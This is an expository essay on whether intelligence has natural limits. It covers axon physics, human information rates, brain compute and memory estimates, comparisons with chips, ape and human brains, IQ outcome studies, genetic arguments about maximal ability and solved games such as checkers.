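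Longer routes mean longer delays. The thinnest axons carry signals at around one metre a second, so a signal would take 150 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. The thickest ones, which have a fatty insulation called myelin, reach about 120 metres a second. But doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40 percent faster. At that rate, doubling the speed takes four times the width and energy, and sixteen times the volume. According to the computational neuroscientist Jan Karbowski, if the bundle joining the brain's two halves grew fast enough to prevent any loss of connections or speed, it would push the halves so far apart that the gain would disappear.

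Making everything smaller fails because thinner axons produce more false spikes. Spikes depend on ion channels, proteins that open and close tiny pores in the membrane, and random heat can open a single channel. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but in an axon only 150 to 200 nanometres across, it can set off a false spike. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, calculated with colleagues that the brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and that slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but would take more energy to operate.

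Laughlin concludes that cortical axons are close to their physical limit, but this does not mean the whole brain is, and Laughlin expects diminishing returns instead of a hard stop. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, explains that the way the cortex folds keeps the brain smaller and faster. Hofman's modelling puts the best brain size at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a modern human brain. Beyond that size, extra tissue would make the brain less efficient. If that is roughly right, even a brain made of ordinary neurons could be considerably better than ours.

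### Ten bits a second

Psychologists have also measured limits on how much the adult brain can hold in mind at once. In 1956 George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan reduced the number to about four. An item can be a familiar group, so a chess master who sees five pieces as one pattern can hold more pieces in mind than a beginner. Even so, people need paper to follow a proof with a dozen interacting parts.

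Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a given task, they work out how many bits it takes to specify what a person did and divide by the time taken. They ignore variations that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. A typist working at 120 words a minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second.

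Slow fingers do not explain the figure of about 10 bits a second, because the rate is similar when people are only taking in information. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one record-holder needed roughly 5.5 seconds to memorise the one presented, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Rates on other tasks range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only an order-of-magnitude figure.

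The brain receives far more information than a person puts out. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, whereas a person's whole output is about 10 bits a second, as much as a single cortical neuron can carry. Zheng and Meister consider the gap unexplained.

Critics have objected that the figure of 10 bits a second leaves out unconscious control of movement. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who has since published a reply with Andrew Pruszynski, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be far higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, similarly notes that turning one face of a Rubik's cube takes precise control of many muscles but counts as only one choice.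 On this view, 10 bits a second measures the slow process of setting goals, while the spinal cord, the body and practised routines produce the detailed movements.

It is also unclear whether the rate is fixed. Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimated in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016) that the processes that select information for conscious attention can handle only 3 to 4 bits a second. Lam and Zénon found in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* (2021) that the rate rises with the difficulty of the task, at least when people correct their movements continuously. People may therefore work below their capacity on easy tasks, though neither study suggests that this capacity reaches thousands of bits a second.

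For the question of a ceiling, the more serious weakness is that the measure ignores how good a choice is. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so a choice of move carries at most about five bits, whether a beginner or the world's best program makes it. A player could therefore become much stronger without exceeding 10 bits a second.

Another limit from the same research may matter more: people think about one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters examine possible moves one after another, although considering several at once would give them a powerful advantage. The brain seems to have enough neurons to do this, since simulations can reproduce simple decisions with only 2,000. Zheng and Meister suggest that the first brains steered animals towards food, and an animal can only go one way at a time. Human thought may have inherited that design. If so, machines have no reason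 to share it, and an operator can already have a thousand copies of a model each try a different approach to a problem. But if a mind needs a single train of thought to keep its plans consistent, large groups of AI agents will have to do extra work to coordinate theirs.

Some people hope to escape the bottleneck by connecting brains directly to computers, which is one aim of Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with the computer at about 10 bits a second, so a telephone would work just as well. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that it may be impossible for any amount of neural engineering to bypass the limit. Jiang leaves open whether a faster inner stream of plans exists, but expects that an interface with far more electrodes would soon have to wait for its user to decide what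 to do next.

### Why evolution did not make people smarter

In 2011 the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued that trade-offs keep mental abilities in check, which would explain why evolution has not already produced greater intelligence, even if it is possible and useful. Some abilities help only up to a point. For example, stimulants can improve attention in people who struggle to concentrate but impair it in people who already concentrate well. Other improvements damage something else. On this view, anyone who tries to raise one mental ability should expect to lose another.

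In 2009, Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg proposed a way to test such arguments. For any supposed improvement, they ask why people have not already evolved it, and they look for three kinds of answer. The first is that conditions, such as the food supply, may have changed. An extra 10 watts for the brain could have been fatal in a famine, but a few biscuits a day would now supply it. The second is that evolution favours traits that leave more descendants, and skill at algebra may not be one of them. The third is that evolution cannot produce some good designs, because every intermediate step has to survive. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* quotes a neurobiologist who compares this to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts.

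All three answers apply to machines even more strongly than to people. Engineers can choose materials that no animal grows, start from scratch and select directly for performance at mathematics. This is the central argument of *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay replying to Kelly and to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Hoel had argued that mental abilities compete, citing savants, who have one extraordinary ability and severe difficulties elsewhere. The essay answers that these abilities are positively correlated in most people, and that some savants function well in general. It also suggests that a machine could switch between styles of thinking to suit the task, which people can do only to a limited extent.

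Some evidence suggests that evolution has found a good design for brains. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at Bremen, points out that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals use the same basic circuits for vision, navigation and memory, even though their brains look nothing alike. Solutions that keep reappearing are often hard to improve. But Roth's examples all consist of neurons, so they can at most show that evolution has found a good way to arrange neurons. Evolution has also had little time to refine the human brain. According to *Messing with the mind*, the hominin braincase tripled in about three million years, though bodies grew as well. Hills and Hertwig give good reason to doubt that a pill could make everyone brilliant, but much less reason to expect a ceiling for machines near the human level, because their argument relies mostly on trade-offs that animals face.

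### How much computing a brain does

In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating how much computing power would match the brain. One method counts the spikes that arrive at synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second on average. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each spike, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain's abilities requires more than 10²¹.

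The range is so wide because nobody knows how much of a neuron's chemistry matters for thinking. If matching a brain takes 10¹³ operations a second, a single H100 could do the work of 100 brains. If it takes 10¹⁵, an H100 could do the work of one, and if it takes 10²¹, matching one brain would require a million H100s and about 700 megawatts for the chips alone. The largest AI data centres contain hundreds of thousands of chips, so unless the true figure is near the top of the range, they already have far more raw computing power than a brain. Carlsmith stressed that having enough computing power does not mean anyone knows how to write the software.

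The brain's memory capacity is just as uncertain. Zheng and Meister calculate that recording the strength of every synapse would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, enough to fill the memory of almost 800 H100 GPUs. But someone who took in 10 bits a second, day and night, for 100 years would learn only about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under four gigabytes. The human genome adds less than one gigabyte. The brain either stores knowledge very inefficiently or takes in a great deal that behavioural tests miss.

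### The same limits in computers

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that increase with computing power: faster input and output, faster processing, larger memory, the ability to move between machines, exact copying, and direct sharing of what each copy learns. The table below compares people and machines on these advantages and on the biological limits described above.

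| Constraint | Human brain | Today's computers |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Neurons fire at most several hundred times a second | AI chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second |
| Signal speed | About 1 to 120 metres a second | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Size | 1.4 kilograms, inside a skull | Buildings full of linked chips |
| Power | About 20 watts | 700 watts for one H100, around a gigawatt for the largest sites |
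| Working memory | A few items | Hundreds of thousands of words for many language models |
| Copying | Impossible | Exact, and usually takes minutes or less |
| Editing | Slow and indirect, through practice, drugs or surgery | Engineers can change any stored number, but rarely know what each one does |
| Sharing what was learned | Speech, at no more than about 39 bits a second | Identical systems can exchange billions of bits a second |

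A chip's clock is about ten million times faster than a neuron, as the first row of the table shows, but a language model's speed advantage over a person is far smaller. Producing each token (a word or part of a word) takes a long chain of calculations, and for every token the chip also has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. An H100 can read its entire 80-gigabyte memory about 42 times a second, so a model that fills the chip and uses every parameter can produce at most 42 tokens a second for one user. Spreading the model over many chips makes it faster. At 100 tokens a second, or roughly 75 words, it would write nearly 40 times as fast as the expert typist.

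Copying makes a greater difference. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte each, and a fast network link can transfer it in 20 seconds. A person talking at 39 bits a second would need about 6,500 years to pass on the same number of bits. Much of what human experts learn over decades therefore dies with them. Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems can pool what they learn during training by averaging the changes to their parameters. They also warn that a record of someone else's experience is not always enough to learn from, because watching decisions may not reveal what caused the results.

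### Trade-offs of silicon

Computers have trade-offs of their own, and some resemble the brain's. The power a chip uses rises with its clock speed multiplied by the square of its voltage, and faster switching needs a higher voltage. Doubling the speed can therefore take up to eight times the power, all of which turns into heat. This is why clock speeds have risen little since about 2005. Chip designers instead added more units that work in parallel, an arrangement closer to that of the cortex. If Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ is right, an H100 needs 35 times as much power as a brain for the same amount of computing, but a gigawatt site can draw as much power as 50 million brains.

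Communication is a problem for chips as well as neurons. Fetching a number from main memory can take over 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. An H100 chip can exchange about 3.35 terabytes a second with its own memory, 0.9 with chips in the same server and typically only 0.05 with those in other servers. Engineers therefore place the parts of a model that exchange the most data close together, much as large brains group similar neurons into modules and limit long connections. Adding chips brings diminishing returns for the same reason that adding neurons does, but only at a vastly larger size.

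Current AI systems also need far more data than people do. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, calculates that someone speaking at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to get through the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from that year. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, learned from about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 90 times as many as GPT-3. Needing this much data is a handicap in fields such as cosmology, where nobody can collect more at will. But it seems to be a weakness of current learning methods, not of machines in general. People learn language from perhaps a hundred million words, and their genome is too small to hold much knowledge in advance. Much more efficient learning methods must therefore exist.

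Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, argues that narrow bandwidth is partly an advantage. As Genewein and colleagues summarise the argument, people can communicate so little that they have to build rich internal models of the world and of each other, and compress what they know into abstractions. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to form concepts, or may form very different ones. Lawrence measures the constraint by dividing a system's internal processing by its rate of input and output. Assuming 10¹⁵ operations and 10 bits a second, a person performs about 100 trillion operations for every bit communicated, compared with about 140 for every bit an H100 can exchange with neighbouring chips.

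Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to show how limits produce structure. A computer can solve any cube in 20 moves or fewer by consulting a huge table of shortest solutions. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet and work in stages that anyone can understand. Griffiths expects intelligence without human limits to differ in character, but not necessarily to be weaker.

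Limited storage, like limited bandwidth, forces compression. The largest version of Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, which take up about 470 gigabytes, while its training text would fill more than 100 terabytes. The model cannot store all of that text, so it can predict it well only by finding regularities in it. Language models also learn from human writing, which already contains the abstractions that people developed under their own limits. Genewein and colleagues think this helps to some degree but are unsure whether it is enough. The 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture suggests that machines can at least produce useful new constructions, although Moshkovitz found the central one alien.

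## Differences between species and between people

Physics and neuroscience set outer limits on what a brain or a computer can do, but they don't show how much a somewhat better brain would achieve. Existing brains offer some evidence. Chimpanzee and human brains have much the same layout, yet chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts and people have landed on the Moon. If a modest change to the brain made that much difference, another might do the same. The differences between people are far smaller, but psychologists have tested millions of people and followed some for decades.

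### A larger brain on the same plan

A human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*. Size alone cannot explain the difference in ability, because an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours. Herculano-Houzel compares brains by counting neurons. She dissolves brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float evenly, then counts the nuclei in a few drops to calculate a total for the whole brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that few of an elephant's neurons are in the cortex, because 97.5 percent are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement.

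| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | About 8 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | About 8 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The totals for apes come from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain*. The cortical figures for apes are rougher and are based on the estimate in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* that people have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes.

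Apart from these numbers, the human brain looks ordinary for a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a paper from Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that it has the mass expected for its number of neurons and the usual balance between the cortex and the rest of the brain. Its cortex has the same layers as an ape's, with the same kinds of cell in similar proportions. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that much of the extra size may come from small changes in gene regulation that prolong growth before birth. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* mentions the simplest conclusion, that people may be cleverer just because they have more neurons.

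There are two problems with that idea, which would otherwise be good news for anyone hoping to improve AI by making systems larger. First, a 2014 count found about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, more than twice the human number. Second, the number varies greatly between people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of human cortical neurons, and in each the highest count was about double the lowest or more. In one, counts ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion. Some of that spread may be measurement error, but if the number of cortical neurons alone explained the differences in ability between species, some healthy adults would have the abilities of a gorilla.

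### What evolution paid for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superhuman AI, makes a different argument from the same comparison in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He says the human brain is four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he attributes most of the human advantage to better "algorithms", the ways the brain processes information. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a larger brain had been enough to turn an early hominid into a human, the change should have taken much less than five million years.

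The growth of the brain is still informative, because brains use a lot of energy. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same work on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were worth little, animals would do best to use the saved energy elsewhere, and brains would shrink over time. Hominid brains grew, so as their algorithms improved, extra thinking must have become worth more to our ancestors than the food it required. Yudkowsky adds that the increase was only fourfold. This counts against the view that every equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last, at least between apes and people.

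The argument is weaker evidence about intelligence above the human range. Evolution favors intelligence only when it leads to more surviving descendants, and John von Neumann, a mathematician whose colleagues often called him the cleverest person they had met, had one child. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than ours, which suggests to Yudkowsky that there has been no strong recent selection for bigger brains. This may be because bigger brains made birth more difficult, or because more thinking no longer led to more children.

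### Did culture do most of the work?

Thousands of people worked together to land astronauts on the Moon, using mathematics and metallurgy that earlier generations had developed. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our species dominates the planet because people learn from each other, not because individuals are good at solving problems. He gives the example of Robert Burke and William Wills, whose expedition ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people, who had lived there for thousands of years, ate nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills tried to live on it too, but they did not know the full method of preparing it, and both men died.

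The timing fits Henrich's view too. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and had brains of roughly modern size for most of that time, but nobody farmed until about 12,000 years ago. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly argues that modern people can reshape the planet because of their knowledge and tools, since their bodies and brains have hardly changed. It describes them as already "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. Chollet's 2017 essay points to children who grew up without human company and never developed normal human abilities.

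If this is right, the chimpanzee comparison exaggerates how much a better brain helps. As Yudkowsky puts the objection, our ancestors may have crossed a threshold at which knowledge began to build up from one generation to the next. A species can cross that threshold only once, so a machine cleverer than people would not get the same enormous benefit.

But apes have had the chance to learn human culture, and they have learned little of it. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home like a child, and after years of training she could say four words. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, so in 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching signs from American Sign Language to another chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned about 130. A six-year-old knows thousands of words, and no ape brought up among people has learned to read a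 book.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues looked for the source of the difference by giving the same tests to more than 100 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but were far better at learning a solution by watching someone else. That supports Henrich's claim about what makes people special, but it also means that the talent for culture is a property of the human brain. Becoming an engineer takes both a human brain and schooling, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between brains and culture as if they contributed separately.

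It is also unclear how far past the threshold people are. Yudkowsky imagines thousands of copies of Einstein who could pass complete skills to each other, and suggests that people may be 1 percent of the way over the threshold, not 99 percent. People had been talking for tens of thousands of years and writing for about five thousand when printing made books cheap, and an enormous acceleration in science and industry followed. This history counts against the objection that going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot.

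The culture objection weakens the idea that a mind somewhat better than ours would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, because that gap depends so much on a change that has already happened, when people began to accumulate knowledge through culture. But if accumulated knowledge made people powerful, machines that can make exact copies of what they learn have an advantage even without better algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people can become more powerful by using those machines as tools. That may be true as long as people can still direct the machines.

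### What the spread of IQ shows

IQ tests work because mental abilities tend to go together. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely to be good at number puzzles and at imagining how an object looks when rotated. Psychologists call what the tests have in common the general factor, or g. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) reports that people who retake a test a year later get similar scores. The correlations are about 0.9 to 0.95, where 1 would mean that the second scores could be predicted exactly from the first.

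IQ is usually calculated on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 points. On such a curve, the top person out of eight billion is about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, which gives an IQ of about 195. This score is based only on the person's rank and the size of the population. If the population doubled and none of the newcomers were cleverer, the same person's IQ would rise by one to two points, even though their ability had not changed.

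The most intelligent of eight billion people could be slightly above average or far above it. The tallest man on record was 2.72 metres, about 1.6 times the average height, while the richest person alive has millions of times the average wealth. IQ scores can't show whether intelligence varies more like height or wealth, because test makers fit the scores to a bell curve however large the underlying differences in ability are.

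Test scores can also rise without a matching rise in intelligence. Over the twentieth century, scores on some tests rose by up to 30 points, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. If intelligence had risen as much as the scores, the average person in 1900 would have been intellectually disabled by today's standards, which is absurd. Flynn argued that modern life taught people to reason about abstractions and hypothetical cases. Hsu compares the trend with height, which rose by almost two standard deviations in Europe as food and hygiene improved. Genes cannot have changed much in a century, so people in 1900 were performing below their genetic potential.

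### Whether more ability keeps helping

Many people believe that IQ stops mattering above about 120. Chollet argues something similar in his essay, noting that the physicist Richard Feynman reportedly scored 126 and that most people with exceptional scores achieve nothing exceptional. If that belief were generally true, a machine might gain little from being much cleverer than a good graduate student.

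A few famous scores are weak evidence, and the scores of other scientists point in the opposite direction. In the early 1950s the psychologist Anne Roe gave difficult tests to 64 eminent scientists, and according to Hsu their median scores were about four standard deviations above the mean. But studies that select people who have already succeeded cannot show how many others with the same scores did nothing remarkable.

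The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) avoids this by testing children. Since 1971 it has given the SAT, a test for American university applicants, to gifted students by the age of 13. At 17, nearly all of them would have scored close to the maximum, which would have hidden the differences between them. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) divide more than 2,300 participants, all from the top 1 percent in ability, into four equal groups by score and compare their lives more than 25 years later. The highest group was more likely than the lowest to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or a high income. In one such comparison, 13.2 percent of the top quarter had patents, against 4.8 percent of the bottom quarter. For incomes in the national top 5 percent, the figures were 10.5 and 4.8 percent.

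SMPY also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 percent earned a doctorate, compared with under 2 percent of the population, and 15 percent obtained a patent, compared with about 1 percent. In a similar group of 259 people at Duke University, 37 percent earned a doctorate and 9 percent obtained a patent.

Even among people, a single number for intelligence leaves out a lot, because the kind of ability matters as well as the amount. Kimberley Ferriman Robertson and colleagues concluded in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis* (2010) that a gifted child's overall level predicts how much they will achieve, while the balance between their mathematical, verbal and spatial skills predicts the field. In another SMPY group, 160 of 563 people had published research or obtained a patent by age 48. Their mathematical and verbal scores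 at 13 explained 10.5 percent of the variation in which kind of creative work they did, and adding a spatial test raised this to 18 percent.

Hoel, the neuroscientist who argued that mental abilities compete, has a different objection, quoted in a reader's comment on Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*. In one SMPY study, 95 percent of the participants had skipped grades or taken advanced courses, so better opportunities may partly explain their success. This is a fair criticism of comparisons with the general public, but it matters less for comparisons within the top 1 percent, unless the highest scorers received much more help than the others. One follow-up of gifted students also found few differences in adult life between those who had moved ahead early and similar students who had not.

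In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good* (2021), Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a threshold in ordinary populations above which greater ability stops helping. They used four studies that had followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, some since 1957. A straight line relating ability in youth to later results explained between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. Allowing the line to bend, as it would if the benefits ran out, explained only another 0.1 percent on average. They found no threshold and practically no harm from high ability.

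Samples like these contain very few extraordinary people. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 65 of 48,558 people would score above 145, and one or two above 160. The finding is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, but it provides almost no evidence about people as able as von Neumann.

Another problem with using any of these results to predict what more intelligence would do for the world is that many of the rewards are competitive. A cleverer applicant may get a university post that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, and society gains only the difference between their work. Making everyone cleverer would not put more people in the top 5 percent of incomes. Patents and publications are better measures of new contributions, but researchers also race each other to the same discoveries.

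### The plateau among Swedish top earners

One large study did find a plateau. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on military service tests with their later pay. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The best-paid 1 percent scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

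The test could fail to show a rise in ability among the very best paid. The Swedish army reports results on a nine-point scale, and by design a 9 covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, about 4 percent of men. Someone with an IQ of 127 and someone with an IQ of 160 would both get a 9.

It does not explain the plateau, though. If the highest earners were exceptionally able, most of them would have scored 9, but their average was close to 7. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, notes that in Sweden the proportion with the top mark falls steeply among the best-paid 3 percent. Finland's army uses the same nine-point scale, but Terviö found no plateau there. The proportion of men with the top mark kept rising with pay, reaching 29 percent among the top 1 percent of earners. Replacing the nine-point marks with much finer scores barely changed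 the shape of the curve.

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö later studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), ability rose most steeply among the highest earners in both countries. Nobody has fully explained why Sweden looks different, but one possible reason is that the Swedish study counted only wages. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023), in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, found that Swedish men's test scores predict income from capital much better than they predict earnings from work. But Terviö's Finnish figures also leave out capital income, although they include earnings from the men's own businesses.

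Even a real plateau would not show that extra ability is useless, because Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how able the top earners are, not how much the most able men earn. Suppose 10,000 fairly able men each have a 1 percent chance of reaching a top job, and 100 brilliant men each have a 20 percent chance. Then 100 fairly able men and 20 brilliant ones will reach the top. The brilliant men are twenty times as likely to succeed, but five out of six men at the top are not brilliant. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes models by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which luck, or early success that leads to more success, can make the very top performers less skilled on average than those just below them.

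Terviö instead compared average earnings across levels of ability, and found that in Finland they rose at every level, slightly faster near the top. Invention follows the same pattern. About 7 percent of Finnish men with the best mark for visual reasoning had filed patents, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. Still, intelligence is a small part of what makes people rich. If pay followed test scores exactly, the top 1 percent of earners would score about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on average. In Finland and Norway, they score only one standard deviation above the median earner.

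### How far genes could go

Nobody has ever met a person whose intelligence is ten standard deviations above the mean, so studies of existing people cannot show whether such a person is possible. Hsu, a physicist who later co-founded an embryo-testing company, argues from genetics that people far beyond von Neumann could exist. Genes clearly affect test scores. Hsu cites score correlations of 0.77 between identical twins raised apart and 0.05 between unrelated children raised in the same family. But genes explain less of the variation where many children are poor or badly schooled.

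The argument assumes that very many genetic variants each have a tiny effect, and that the effects add up. Suppose the genome has N places where a person can have a helpful or an unhelpful variant. Everyone has two copies of each place, so there are 2N copies. If each copy is equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful, the average person has N helpful copies, and the standard deviation is √(N/2). The best possible genome has 2N helpful copies, which is N more than average, or N/√(N/2) = √(2N) standard deviations above it.

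Hsu estimates that roughly 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence. The average person would then have 10,000 helpful copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 71, and the best genome would be about 141 standard deviations above the mean. Someone like von Neumann, at six standard deviations above the mean, would have only about 424 more helpful copies than average. The chance of inheriting all 20,000 is one in 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰, so luck alone would almost certainly never produce such a person.

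The estimate depends on how common the variants are. Hsu's own rough calculation gives √N, or 100 standard deviations. The same notes also consider rare harmful variants, each with a frequency of 10 percent. An average person would have about 1,000 of them, and removing 33 or so would raise ability by one standard deviation. Removing them all would add only about 30 standard deviations, which is still nearly five times as far above the mean as the top person out of eight billion.

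Breeders have changed other traits greatly. In a maize experiment that began in the late nineteenth century, the high-oil and low-oil strains now differ by 32 times the original standard deviation after more than 100 generations of selection, and the genetic variation has not run out. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. But farm hens are near a ceiling because their bodies take about a day to form an egg, so breeders have little left to gain, however many helpful genetic variants remain.

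### Why the sum may not hold so far out

Height shows the problem with taking Hsu's figures literally. By Hsu's estimate, about 10,000 variants also affect height, and their effects also add up among existing people. One standard deviation is about seven centimetres in men, so a man 30 standard deviations above the mean would be nearly four metres tall, and one at 141 would be over eleven. His heart and bones would fail long before that. Adding up small effects works well for differences between existing people, and Hsu's argument for it concerns those differences. The effects may not keep adding up in a body unlike any that has ever lived.

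Side effects are another difficulty, because most variants influence more than one trait. Holstein cows bred for milk became less fertile, and chickens bred to grow fast often have weak legs and failing hearts. Some variants linked to higher test scores also slightly raise the chance of autism or short-sightedness. Combining thousands of them could damage a brain, even if one or two did no noticeable harm. Even a brain with the best genome would still face the limits on wiring and energy that apply to every brain made of neurons.

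Researchers are far from being able to test any of this. In 2014 Hsu predicted that within ten years they could estimate both height and cognitive ability from DNA. For height this largely came true. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues used data on 5.4 million people to identify about 12,000 variants, close to Hsu's estimate. Together these variants predicted around 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. Prediction works much less well for cognitive ability. In 2018 James Lee and colleagues studied the education of 1.1 million people, and the resulting genetic score explained 7 to 10 percent of the variation in cognitive test results. Such scores predict differences between siblings less well, because they partly reflect the families children grow up in.

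The practical gains are therefore small. Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. In 2024 The Guardian reported that an American company, Heliospect Genomics, was offering to rank 100 embryos and promising a gain of more than six IQ points. Poor prediction means that nobody knows which genome would be best. It is not evidence that the best genome would be ordinary, so it does not count against Hsu's main claim.

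Hsu's argument would matter even if the effects kept adding up only to ten standard deviations, rather than 30 or 141. A person at that level would be much further above von Neumann than most professors are above the average. Maize and cattle suggest that a shift of that size is often possible before the side effects become unmanageable. Human ability is therefore probably below the limit even for brains made of human neurons, though how far below is very uncertain.

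### Minds built differently

Hsu thinks people differ mostly in how the same biological "gadgets" are combined. Every participant in SMPY and every Swedish conscript had slow neurons, a working memory of a few items and a brain of roughly the same size. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain volume and IQ at only about 0.3, and von Neumann did not need a head twice as large as other people's. The SMPY and conscript studies therefore can't show what would happen if a mind had ten times the memory or could exchange skills with its copies.

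Differences between people also can't show the value of very long chains of reasoning. Neurons fire so slowly that a brain can perform at most about 100 sequential steps per second. Yudkowsky calculates that a computer processor from 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day, which would take a brain more than 30,000 years. Each of the computer's steps is very simple, but no two people differ in a comparable way.

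IQ can't be used to place a machine on the human scale. A test of a few puzzles predicts how well a person will do at other things because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Current AI systems have uneven abilities, so one that solves every puzzle on the test may still fail at a job that any person with the same score could do.

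## Games in which the best possible play is known or can be estimated

Games can measure people and machines on the same scale, which IQ tests cannot do. The rules stay fixed, every game ends in a definite result, and the same players can meet thousands of times. For a few games, researchers have worked out perfect play, so they can see how far the best humans fell short of it. The best checkers players had almost no room left to improve, but machines have played Go considerably better than the best humans.

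### Three solved games

Researchers count a game as solved when they know the result if neither player makes a mistake, and have a strategy that guarantees at least that result from the starting position. Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) reports a proof that the game is a draw, as grandmasters had guessed for decades. The researchers, who began the project in 1989, worked backwards from finished games to compute the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also worked forwards from the opening, following lines of play until each one reached a position they had already computed. They could skip most positions because, to prove that a player can avoid defeat, they needed only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves.

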